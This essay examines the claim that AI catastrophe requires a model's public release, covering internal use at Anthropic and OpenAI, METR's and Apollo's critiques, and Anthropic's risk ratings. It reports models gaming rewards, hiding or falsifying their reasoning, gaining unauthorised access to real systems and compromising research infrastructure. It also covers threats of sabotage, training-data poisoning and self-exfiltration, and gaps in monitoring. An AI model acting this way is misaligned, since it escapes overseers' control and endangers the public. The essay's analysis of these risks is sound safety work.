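# Internal use of unreleased AI models and the argument "we would not release it"

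## What withholding a model means, and the argument built on it

The developer of a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached, does not have to release it to the public. It may withhold the finished model for a few months or permanently, and its own staff may work with it the whole time. Internal use is practical work with a model by the developer's own staff and software; much of the literature calls this "internal deployment". Some people put the risk of an AI catastrophe near zero partly because they expect that no company would release a truly dangerous model. How reassuring that expectation is depends on what a withheld model can do while the company keeps it.

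On 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they offer the public. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Mills reports no decision by either company, and her sources are anonymous, so her account is better evidence of what employees fear than of how the models behave.

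Both fears are about problems that are present on the developer's own machines before any outsider uses the model. The first concerns reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. As models grow more capable, they get better at gaming the reward, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The second concerns monitoring, because researchers used to read a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions early, but Mills's sources describe internal models that hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version of it.

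The two companies gave different answers on the record. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. That concession is somewhat credible, since a developer that withholds a model would benefit if people believed that withholding it settled the safety question. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which summarises the Axios report, one option under discussion is to offer outsiders narrower products for enterprise work, science and mathematics and keep the full models internal. Researchers warned that testing and using the models internally would still carry risk.

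### From training to release

A model can pass through five stages: training, testing, internal use, limited release and release. The number of people who can run it usually grows along the way.

During training, only the team in charge and the developer's own systems have access. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. The developer's evaluators then test the model, often with invited outsiders. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, it engaged more than 50 of them, and they worked with early versions of the model.

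Internal use opens the model to the developer's staff in general and to its automated systems. A recent example is the model Anthropic calls "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release the model but used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model acts over many steps with tools such as a code terminal. In a limited release, the developer gives the model to selected outside organisations. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, after testing it internally and sharing it with an even smaller group. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic were both turning to what Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls "selective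 access" for their most cyber-capable models. The last stage, release, makes a model available to the public or to paying customers in general.

The stages overlap, and a model can stop at any of them. The model may also change between stages. OpenAI's testers found that an early version of GPT-4, which followed instructions with minimal safeguards, gave more detailed guidance on illegal activities than the launch version, which OpenAI had trained to refuse many harmful requests. A promise about what the public will get may therefore concern a more restricted version than the one employees have already used.

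Withholding a model also does not show whether a company thinks it is dangerous, because companies have other reasons to hold models back. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory models it trains without intending to release. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* lists several motives for restricting access to powerful models: profit, since a company's tools could help its rivals catch up; national security, which was Anthropic's stated reason; and, on some people's reading, building a lead long enough to allow a later pause.

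### The argument in steps

The reassurance that a developer "would not release it" amounts to a short argument:

1. An AI catastrophe can happen only if a developer releases a dangerous model.
2. A developer would not release a dangerous model.
3. So the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold. One of them, the release premise, is that catastrophe requires release. It is easy to leave out because "they would never release it" sounds like a complete answer.

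For some harms the release premise is nearly right. A stranger who wants a chatbot's help with a phishing campaign needs access to the chatbot, and withholding the model denies him that access. But the premise is that every route to catastrophe depends on release, so a single route that bypasses release is enough to refute it. Internal use leaves several possible routes. An agent with access to the company's network may do damage that nobody asked for, an employee may use the model for his own ends, and a thief can copy the model file. Mills attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, to unreleased models. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a model can harm people outside the company before it is released.

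The claim about the developer's restraint has a different weakness, which is that it covers only release. A company can keep its promise not to release a model and immediately start using it on its own code. It may even have more reason to do so, because the abilities that make a model too dangerous to sell, such as skill at finding flaws in software, also make it useful to engineers.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer can only hold back a model that it has recognised as dangerous, and part of the evidence comes from using it. The decision about release can therefore come after internal use has already created the risk. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes that Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview records alarming behaviour by earlier versions during internal use.

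A defender could repair the argument by claiming that no developer would use a dangerous model internally either. This claim needs its own support, because customers, journalists and regulators can see a release, while few people outside a company can see what its staff do with an unreleased model. Developers did pause some internal use in 2026, which gives the claim some support. But confidence that a company will behave well under public scrutiny does not justify the same confidence about conduct the public cannot observe.

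### How release became the point of control

Treating release as the decisive moment made sense when the habit began. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-2, a text-writing model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and would not publish it. It released a much smaller version and withheld the large model's weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI was worried that outsiders would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonations, faked social-media posts and spam. There was little reason to worry about OpenAI's own staff. By the company's account, GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, did worse on technical ones, and occasionally described fires burning under water.

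In May 2019 OpenAI called its approach staged release. It would publish a family of models gradually, smallest first, so that people had time to study each one before the next appeared. It published a version with 345 million parameters and shared two larger ones, including the full model, with partners in AI and security research. The company judged that many other groups could already train a model as capable as the one it was publishing. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI predicted that staged release and sharing with partners would together become a foundation of responsible publication in AI. The scheme determined which models people outside the company could get, and when.

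The period before release became much more important with GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that it had spent more than six months after training making the model safer before its public launch in March 2023. Some of the testing in those months went beyond what a customer might do with the model. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. These abilities matter as soon as a model is running anywhere, but OpenAI included the test in its preparations for a product launch.

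Formal review at the time also applied only to deployment. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main partner, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes, according to Microsoft (2023), dated from 2021. A model above a set level of capability triggered a review before its first release or later deployment. OpenAI (2023) said the board did not cover earlier steps, such as whether to train a model. GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify for review. OpenAI was training its frontier models on Microsoft's supercomputers, so both companies had a stake in a model long before the board reviewed it.

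Developers had given some attention to the stages before release. The same OpenAI document mentions investment in protecting unreleased weights from thieves and insiders, and it announces a Preparedness Framework, a policy meant to provide oversight throughout development. But the only body it describes as having the power of approval ruled on deployment.

### The first full statements of the gap

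In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, directly criticized this approach in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR said its own past work had also focused on testing before release. It argued that this practice is borrowed from the testing of ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards because the main danger is to the buyer, and a car that never leaves the factory does not endanger a driver. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while its maker merely possesses it or uses it in private.

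METR named theft, misuse by insiders, and models that pursue goals their developer never intended as risks. Testing before release does little about theft, because a model can be stolen before then. It cannot prevent misuse by employees if the testing happens after they have begun using the model. It also comes too late to stop an agent that sabotages research or tries to copy its own weights out of the company during internal use or training.

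According to a footnote in the same piece, a developer can end the risk of customer misuse by withdrawing a model from customers, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use. Training is harder to reverse, because the weights remain and someone may steal them even if the company never trains the model further. On this view, withholding a model leaves a risk of theft for as long as the weights exist and their security is imperfect.

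METR still wanted developers to test models before release. It called such tests probably necessary because they can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside users and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. It asked that, at a minimum, developers also test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights of existing models before building stronger ones, and disclose how they make these decisions, even for models the public never sees. METR based its case on reasoning and on comparisons with pathogen research and nuclear technology. It cited no incident in which an unreleased model had harmed outsiders; the Hugging Face break-in came eighteen months later.

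Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published the first long treatment of the subject in April 2025. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". The word "access" means that a model can count as internally deployed before anyone does useful work with it. The word "exclusively" means that a model no longer counts once outsiders have it too, even though employees may still use it in exactly the same ways. This exclusion is awkward for judging risk, because releasing a model does not make its use inside the company any safer.

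Stix and colleagues argue that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. A model that can do the work of AI researchers replaces a developer's scarcest and most expensive labour, and the gain from using it could far exceed the income from selling access. If the leading company stands to take most of the market, it also has a motive to keep its best model from rivals. They argue that developers have weaker incentives to make an internal system safe, because much of the pressure for safety comes from reputation and customers. They go on to describe two dangers. A model could covertly pursue its own aims while helping to build its successors, and a company could accumulate great power without the public noticing.

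Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence. They noted that Meta had used a tool for generating software tests only on its own platforms, and that an Anthropic employee had described having a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. They also cited GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before release. That fits their definition, which counts access, but OpenAI's account of those months describes safety work and does not indicate how much staff used the model for ordinary tasks. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence of what internal systems could reach within a company, such as its code, its computing power or the weights of other models. Sixteen months later, Anthropic supplied some of the missing information when it disclosed that a model it did not plan to release was already writing code for the company and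 generating data.

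## Find out whether a risk estimate depends on release

The argument that a company "would not release it" makes its assumption about release explicit, but a person who estimates a risk at "less than one percent" may have made the same assumption without writing it down. Readers can check by taking the reason given for the low estimate, replacing "released" with "used by anyone, including the developer", and seeing whether the reason still supports the estimate.

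Suppose an analyst puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below one in a thousand because no company would release a model that could shut down a power grid. Replacing "release" with "use" turns the reason into the claim that no company would let anyone, including its own engineers, use such a model. The analyst could defend the original claim by pointing to lawsuits, bad press and regulators, but these do much less to discourage private use. The estimate may still be right, but the analyst has not yet given a reason for it.

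Writers use "deployed" in two senses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 was "deployed first within Anthropic, then released externally", which counts the company's own use as deployment. Other writers mean a product launch. If an author defines the word, the reader can rely on that definition; otherwise, the reader can try both senses to see whether the risk estimate changes. Some reassurances contain no such word, so the reader has to work out what the author expects a careful developer to refuse to do, such as building the model, running it, giving it control of something, or selling it.

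### Appeals to engineers' good sense

The psychologist Steven Pinker made an appeal of this kind in *Possible Minds*, a 2019 collection of essays on AI. He argued that the disaster scenarios require people who are clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works". In his view, AI resembles other technologies, which engineers develop in small steps and test before use.

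Pinker expects engineers to refuse to hand over control, and he does not mention release here. With the substitution, his claim becomes that engineers would not let anyone, themselves included, rely on a powerful AI before they had tested how it works. That is less certain than the original, because engineers learn how a model behaves partly by using it for work, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Internal use can also grow without a single handover. A team can give a model access to some code in one month and to training runs in the next, and each step will look small compared with the last. Pinker's point about testing therefore does not cover internal use, and anyone who bases a near-zero risk estimate on it needs further support.

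The objection does not apply to Pinker's other arguments. He denies that an intelligent system would automatically want power, and he rejects the picture of intelligence as a single scale that rises without limit. *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, by the writer Richard Hanania, contains an email exchange between the two that grew out of Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. If extra intelligence does bring diminishing returns, a very intelligent model would be less dangerous both in a customer's office and in the developer's.

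Pinker's answer to an imagined doomsday computer is not to build one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same argument to the BBC in June 2023, saying that if people realise a system is unsafe, they just won't build it. This argument also covers internal use, because nobody can use a model that does not exist. But although smaller models may give some warning, a developer can only find out what a particular model can do by training at least a version of it. The reassurance would then have to be that the developer will not use the model, which LeCun's remark did not address. Like Pinker, LeCun has arguments that do not depend on anyone's restraint. He doubts that today's language models lead to human-level intelligence, and he thinks intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

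### Carlsmith's estimate and his meaning of "deployed"

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) takes seriously the argument that people will have the good sense not to deploy a dangerous system. He writes that people would stop flying if engineers could not stop planes from crashing, and that everyone involved in creating a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to keep it from getting out. He accepts that developers will not intentionally deploy a system that is obviously useless or badly behaved. He worries about a system that is very useful and does well in every test, because people will find it hard not to use.

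He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans, confine them to a laboratory, and reward them with food for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for their users, and they would seize power if that got them more food. Carlsmith thinks it would become increasingly hard not to use them. The example fits internal use well because the chimpanzees could influence the world through their vaccine designs and campaign strategies without leaving the laboratory.

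Carlsmith similarly defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves the development or testing environment and enters "a position of real-world influence", even if it has that influence only through people who follow its instructions. By this definition, a withheld model that runs a company's operations or advises its executives has been deployed, even if it has no customers. It is less clear whether a model that only writes research code has been deployed, because Carlsmith treats systems in the laboratory as not yet deployed. He compares deployment to the point where a product "launches", "ships" or starts really getting "used", and only the last of these clearly covers use by a developer's own staff.

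Carlsmith counts a system's escape from its training environment as "unintentional deployment" if the system gains influence outside. He thinks failures before deployment are preferable, other things equal, because the developer has more control at that stage. But he warns that the developer may not notice them, since a system that seeks more influence has a reason to behave well until it gets it.

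His estimate concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. He gives six claims about the period up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
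3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, if deployed, is much harder than building systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting reduction in what humanity's future could be worth: 95%.

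Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low values at every step gave about 1%, while using high values gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

The release premise could affect the third and fourth claims in this calculation, which are about deployed systems. A reader might take "deployed" to mean "released", be confident that no company would release such a system, and cut the fourth probability from 65% to 10%, which would lower the total to about 0.8%. But under Carlsmith's definition, the reader can't justify that cut without also explaining why the developer would not use the system itself and why the system could not escape.

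Even so, the 5% leaves out some harms from internal use. Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true. One of his examples is the unintentional deployment of a system that nobody found attractive to deploy. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the six claims. He does not count cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so his figure would exclude an executive using a withheld model to take control of a government.

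### Low estimates that rest on other grounds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, produced much lower estimates. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records, and specialists in the risks under discussion. They forecast alone and in teams, and tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Neither figure is directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because humanity could lose power permanently without dying out.

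The forecasters with low estimates gave reasons that mostly don't depend on release. They doubted that AI would become powerful enough within the century, or that it would have any motive to kill people. They also pointed out how hard it would be to kill everyone on Earth, including people in remote places. That difficulty is the same wherever the model runs, so the substitution doesn't affect that reason. The expectation that people would notice a danger and respond in time depends more on release. People can't respond to warning signs they haven't seen, and if the signs appear during internal use, regulators and the public may learn of them only if the company tells them.

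A median can't show whether a risk estimate depends on release, because forecasters can give the same number for different reasons. Two superforecasters might both say 0.4%, one because she thinks extinction is physically difficult and the other because he trusts companies to keep dangerous models off the market. Only the second would have to reconsider after the substitution. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, which matters more for the first kind of reason. Doubts about what AI will be able to do need checking against what it has done since, but that is a separate question from release.

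Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on slow adoption. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy, and argue that the last is slow, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, partly because they expect people to trust a system with consequential decisions only after seeing it perform reliably in less critical work.

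Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds when a model is used internally instead of released. If hospitals, banks and armies will take decades to hand important work to AI, one company's private use of a stronger model does not change that. But the expectation that AI will earn trust in minor work first is weaker for developers, who adopt their own models earlier than anyone else and give them some critical work. By February 2026 Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 in research, model training, security and the safeguards on its own products, in some settings without a human operator. Slow adoption in the wider economy does not delay this kind of use. Someone who relies on Narayanan and Kapoor for a low risk estimate can keep their argument about the wider economy, but needs separate evidence about how quickly and carefully AI companies adopt their own systems.

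### Ratings that count internal use

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it considers all of its models, "including those we run only internally". One of the report's four threat categories is sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The organisation can be the developer itself. Anthropic gives priority to versions of this threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It considers such an impact very unlikely if models cannot reliably carry out complex technical work and humans review what they do, and highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. The report rates the current risk "very low but not negligible".

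One rating in the same report does depend on release, for a sensible reason. It concerns individuals or small groups with limited resources who use AI to obtain known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's defences include filters that check conversations as they happen, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and rewards for people who report ways around them. These defences are mainly aimed at outside users, and letting a few thousand employees use the model adds few people who fit the rating's description. The remaining risk is theft of the weights, which Anthropic's list of defences also covers. An overall figure can therefore pass the test for one kind of harm and fail it for another, so it is worth running the substitution separately for each.

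A rating can also account for internal use and still be inadequately supported. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined another of the February ratings, which put the risk from models automating research and development at very low. METR, which had access to some non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the rating.

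Anthropic's misalignment risk ratings stayed the same for most of a year. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its deployed models as of summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Mythos Preview and again looked at what a model could do from inside an organisation that used it. In June 2026, the summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) gave the alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic then corrected to "very low" to match the detailed section. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August.

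Anthropic's August report breaks the risk down more formally than the earlier ones. It defines misalignment as a property of what a model computes in a particular situation. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model, and if it could affect what the model does. The definition makes no reference to who is using the model, so it applies equally to staff, customers and automated systems. The main calculation then covers misalignment that arises without anyone intending it and does damage through one of eight routes, which include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and copying itself out of the company. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

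risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The company rates the factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, across a broad range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
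| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Rated together with harm: low | Rated together with probability: low | Low |

The first row shows why the factors have to be separate. Anthropic accepts that its models misbehave in known ways, but argues that the risk is low because this behaviour comes from trying too hard to complete a task and does little damage. In the second row, it argues that a model badly misaligned almost everywhere would probably have shown it during training or testing. Anthropic is more worried about the third row, since a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances may never encounter them in a test.

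The low figures for unmitigated harm come from reasoning about internal use. A misaligned model would probably have to try several times to cause harm. Some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, and staff would notice at least one and step in. Anthropic thinks outside use adds less of this risk because it is smaller in volume and more conservative. By this reasoning, an estimate that covered only released models would leave out most of the risk.

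These factors depend on one another more than multiplying them suggests. Many of the ratings rely on the claim that current models are bad at hiding what they are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose that the probability and the unmitigated fraction were each one in ten, which would leave one hundredth of the expected harm. If models turned out to be good at concealment, both factors might rise to one in two. A quarter of the harm would then remain, making the risk twenty-five times higher.

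This helps to explain why the rating rose. Anthropic rated the risk "low" because of "increased uncertainty", not because it had calculated that the expected harm had increased. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the August document's conclusion that its claims taken together imply a very low risk. Anthropic also rates the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately plants in a model as low, and Mowshowitz points out that this alone would keep the total from being any lower.

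Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A contractor's test environment had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the model was deliberately given internet access. In both cases, the testers ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards to measure what they could do. No customer was involved, so an assessment based on what paying users did with Anthropic's models would have missed these incidents.

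Mowshowitz agrees that "low" is the right rating but has little confidence in the argument about monitoring. By his account, models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. He asks why anyone should be sure that it would catch a model's first few attempts at something worse. He also objects that there may be routes to disaster beyond the eight that were addressed.

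The August rating covers only the models Anthropic had by mid-July 2026, including the unreleased Model 2. It accounts for the risk that misalignment in those models corrupts later ones, but does not estimate the risk from stronger models that Anthropic has yet to train. Carlsmith's figure runs to 2070 and the superforecasters' to 2100, so a rating of "low" for Anthropic's mid-2026 models cannot confirm either.

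## Find out what a withheld model does inside the company

A risk estimate that counts internal use needs facts about that use. Developers publish some of them, mostly in system cards, which describe one model and its tests, and in risk reports, which assess all of a company's models at intervals. A reader can go through these documents with five questions:

- Which unreleased models does the company have?
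- Who uses them? It may be a few testers, the whole staff, contractors, or software that starts the models automatically.
- What work do they do?
- What can they reach, and which safeguards are on when they run?
- How far ahead are they of the models the public can use?

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, widespread internal use of an early version had begun six weeks earlier, on 24 February, after a 24-hour review.

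Anthropic held the model back largely because of its skill at hacking. In tests, the model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic said its safety framework, which ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards, did not require it to withhold the model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes models for dangerous abilities, told Axios the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The case is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears, although Anthropic describes the decision as deliberate.

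Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell widely, but let its own employees use it for more kinds of work than outsiders could. More than 40 organisations received the model to find flaws in their own software and in open-source code, and Anthropic restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's staff used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and other agent work. In its April risk update, Anthropic lists the same range of internal uses for the model as for the earlier Opus 4.6, including some without frequent human contact.

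Anthropic also reported in the update that Mythos Preview worked as an agent with its own computing resources but could not manage access controls, the settings that decide who may open which systems. It said the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under consideration, and that restricted access alone could not rule out any of them.

Anthropic left harm through outside use out of this assessment because the general public could not use Mythos Preview. It still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk rose because the model was more capable than its predecessors and staff let it work more independently.

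The strongest Claude model the public could use at the time was Opus 4.6, and Anthropic said the gap between it and Mythos Preview was larger than the gap between earlier releases. Axios reported that Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, while Graham said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". The comparison is loose, since the first number is a count of flaws already found and the second is Graham's estimate of what a model can do. He expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. If he was right, an Anthropic engineer in April had tools that most programmers would not have until at least October.

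### Model 2

Anthropic's August risk report disclosed two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. Mowshowitz writes that Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic does not expect to use it widely, even internally. Model 2 is in heavy use. A list of a company's unreleased models is only a starting point, because some of them may be barely used.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) lists generating training data among the uses of Model 2. This use deserves particular attention because a withheld model that helps produce training data for later models can affect products that reach the public, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the withheld model itself.

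The figures on its lead point in different directions. Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5" for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The most striking numbers come from Anthropic's internal research-coding test, which Mowshowitz describes as a test of substituting for the company's researchers:

| Model | Score | Status in August 2026 |
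|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 62.8% | Internal use only |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | Never generally released |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | Also sold to the public in a restricted form, Fable 5 |

Anthropic designed this test for its own purposes and ran it on its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without Model 2. A score of 62.8% does not mean that Model 2 can do 62.8% of a researcher's job. Comparing the models' scores is better, though that also needs care. Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 12.5 points but the older Mythos Preview by only 8. Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, so a model's result can evidently move by several points for reasons other than general ability. The 8-point lead is therefore safer to quote.

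Model 2's lead was much smaller on a broader measure, AECI, which is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. It was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz takes to be about a month of progress. He suspects that this understates the model's value, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give general skills to a model meant for internal work. If so, the benchmarks used to compare commercial models are a poor guide to this one. Axios reported that Anthropic itself cautioned that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements between models.

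The gap between staff and customers was wider than a comparison with Mythos 5 suggests, because most customers could buy only Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, with added safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model (the version before later training shapes its behaviour) for further training.

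The reported reason for cancelling a release is more useful for judging internal risk than the cancellation, because the fault that stopped the release is also a reason to restrict internal use. A withheld model also remains active if its training continues, because reinforcement learning runs it in test environments, often with tools. This can go wrong. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

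To judge how much OpenAI's staff ran GPT-6.1 Astra, a reader has to rely on figures for the models before it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that on 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company required researchers to run it in higher-security environments. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

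Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the processors in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers found other work for the processors. So a company's statement that it has restricted a dangerous model is evidence only about that model, and the company's internal use of AI may have hardly slowed.

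### The scale of internal use

Figures about internal use tend to lose their definitions when people repeat them. Five of the most quotable, all supplied by the developers, are these:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 agents at a time (Anthropic, September 2026) | Agents running at once on the company's main internal platform | How many of them run on unreleased models, and how much useful work they do |
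| Hundredfold rise in six months (OpenAI, July 2026) | The share of research computing that goes to running models for internal coding | The share at the start, and how OpenAI uses the rest of its computing |
| Rise of about 22 times in six months (OpenAI, July 2026) | The text that agents inside the company process, measured in tokens (short pieces of words) | Whether the agents did the work well |
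| 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday (OpenAI, mid-August 2026) | Total running time of agents in the research organisation, in eight-hour days | How much an agent gets done in eight hours |
| More than $600 a day (OpenAI, mid-August 2026) | The median researcher's use of models, at the prices outside customers pay | What it costs OpenAI |

The hundredfold rise is the easiest to misread. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the growth in internal coding's share of research computing but not the share itself. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have gone from 0.5% to 50%, which is half of OpenAI's research computing, or from 0.01% to 1%, which is a minor use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* repeats the figure as a hundredfold increase in the proportion of "computing power", which a reader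 could easily take to mean all of the company's computers, but the figure covers only research computing.

OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day of human labour, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure, and its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents.

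The use extends well beyond engineers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, median use of Codex, its coding agent, among active users at the company rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. The departments started from different levels, so these multiples don't show which one uses Codex most. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that all such figures come from the company that sells the product. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to show that its staff find Codex indispensable.

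None of these figures separates unreleased models from released ones. In its GPT-5.6 announcement, however, OpenAI says that during internal testing, before general release, average daily output per active researcher was more than twice the highest level it had seen with GPT-5.5. This is direct evidence that staff worked intensively with a model before most customers could.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked for a similar sign in OpenAI's chart of daily spending per researcher, which stayed around $150 into July and then climbed steeply to about $600 in August. His best guess was that employees had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Astra's release in early September fits that guess, but OpenAI was also tightening its controls on Astra while spending rose, which counts somewhat against it. GPT-5.6 could also have caused the rise, since it went on general release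 on 9 July with a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. We can't tell from the chart which explanation is right.

### Which version staff run, and what it can reach

Versions of the same model can have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the company also has a "helpful only" version without any safeguards, which it used for some of its tests. Transformer notes that researchers who evaluate models often work with such versions. When a company describes how safe a model is, the reader needs to check whether the description applies to the version that employees use.

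Safeguards can also be missing by mistake. In August Anthropic said it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It had also just extended its monitoring, in which software checks records of what agents have done, to most other internal use of frontier agents. This is an improvement, but it means monitoring was less complete during the months when staff were already using Mythos Preview and Model 2 heavily.

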